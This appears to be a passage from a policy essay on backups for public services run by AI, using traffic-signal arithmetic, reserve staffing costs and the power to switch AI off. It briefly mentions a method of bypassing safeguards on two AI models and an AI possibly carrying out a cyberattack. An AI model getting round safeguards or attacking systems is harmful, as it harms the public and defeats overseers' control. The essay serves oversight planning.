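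Suppose each lane at a junction can let through 1,800 cars an hour if its light stays green. The evening plan repeats every 90 seconds, with 53 seconds of green for the main road and 27 for the side street, so each lane on the side street can handle 540 cars an hour. If a football match ends and 700 an hour arrive in one of those lanes, its queue grows by 160 cars an hour. The AI would have adjusted the lights. Without it, someone in the control room can switch to a plan with 40 seconds of green for each road. Each lane can then handle 800 cars an hour, which is enough unless the main road is busier than that.

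If the signals may be faulty, they can flash red instead. The Texas transport department's *Flashing Operation* explains that a device called a conflict monitor triggers this when it detects a malfunction. Every driver then has to stop before crossing. If one car crosses every two and a half seconds, the junction handles 1,440 cars an hour, whereas the evening plan could handle 3,200 with one lane in each direction.

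Police officers can direct traffic at busy junctions, but placing two at each of the 500 junctions would take 1,000 officers at once. A city that could spare 80 would have to pick 40 junctions, perhaps those on the way to hospitals.

| What goes wrong | Best machine backup | What people need to do |
|---|---|---|
| An update makes the AI unreliable | The previous version | Check that traffic has recovered |
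| The supplier's cloud fails | Timed plans stored at the junctions | Change plans for matches and accidents |
| The AI's timings slowly get worse | Timed plans, once someone notices | Compare journey times with and without the AI |
| An attacker changes the timings | Flashing red, then timed plans from a clean copy | Reset the signals and direct traffic at the busiest junctions |
| A government shuts down all advanced AI | Timed plans | Count traffic and keep the plans up to date for months |
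| The power fails | Battery-powered signals, if the city has them | Direct traffic by hand |

A second AI supplier isn't the best choice in any of these cases, because timed plans are cheap and good enough. A second supplier would be much more useful for a job that fixed rules do badly, such as reading medical scans.

### Machines first, then people

The traffic example suggests using both kinds of backup in layers. A machine takes over immediately and keeps the service going, while people set priorities, deal with cases the machine can't handle, and decide when to restart the AI. This largely answers the objection that people are too slow, because the city has a day to find more traffic engineers if timed plans can keep traffic moving that long.

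But each layer costs money, and a good first layer makes the second harder to justify. In the staffing example with 625 reservists, the reserve cost $3.2 million a year and was worth buying if a 20-day outage happened once in ten years. If an older AI model could handle nine out of ten such outages, the service would need its reservists only once a century on average. They would save about $0.5 million a year, far less than they cost, so a sensible manager would disband them.

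But the failures that stop a machine backup may also last the longest. If the once-in-a-century outage were a safety shutdown of 120 working days, the human reserve would prevent about $330 million of harm after wages. That averages $3.3 million a year, just enough to cover the reserve's annual cost. Planners should therefore judge a human reserve by the failures that would stop both the AI and its machine backup, rather than by a short outage at one supplier.

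A machine backup also gives staff less practice at taking over. Suppose staff used to take over from the AI four times a year. If a machine now handles nine in ten of those failures, staff take over only once every two and a half years. They therefore need some drills with both the AI and the machine backup switched off.

The machine backup can become outdated too. Timed plans that predate the AI may not account for a new housing estate, and old fraud rules may miss newer tricks. If everyone assumes an outdated backup works, it may be worse than having none, because nobody prepares anything else. The city could reduce this danger by running ten different junctions on timed plans each week, which would test all 500 within a year.

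### The power to switch AI off

Maharaj warned that without a backup, the economic cost would keep people from using an off switch. A machine that can keep paying pensions preserves some of a government's power to stop the AI that normally pays them. It preserves much less if the backup is an older model owned by the company that supplies the AI, and only that company's employees can start it. If every advanced model is under suspicion, the government has only conventional software, safe stops and people left.

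A backup also makes it easier to keep an AI switched off until someone has checked it. Perez describes how a method of bypassing the safeguards on Anthropic's two models worried the government, and how the models returned in stages after the company trained a filter to block that method. If hospitals had been waiting for those models, officials might have accepted weaker evidence.

The opposing argument is that a credible backup encourages people to use riskier AI. Suppose an AI would save a city $1.5 million a year but has a 2% chance each year of a failure that does $100 million of damage. The expected loss is $2 million a year, so the city turns it down. A backup that limits the damage to $40 million reduces the expected loss to $0.8 million a year, and the city goes ahead. This is reasonable if the backup works and costs less than $0.7 million a year. If the backup doesn't work, the city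 has taken on an expected loss of $2 million a year to save $1.5 million.

This objection is strongest against untested backups, and against using any backup as evidence that an AI is safe. People who can run the pumps can keep water flowing after an AI is switched off, but they can't undo a cyberattack it has already carried out. A regulator should therefore ignore the backup when deciding whether an AI is safe enough to use, and separately require proof that the service can continue without the AI.
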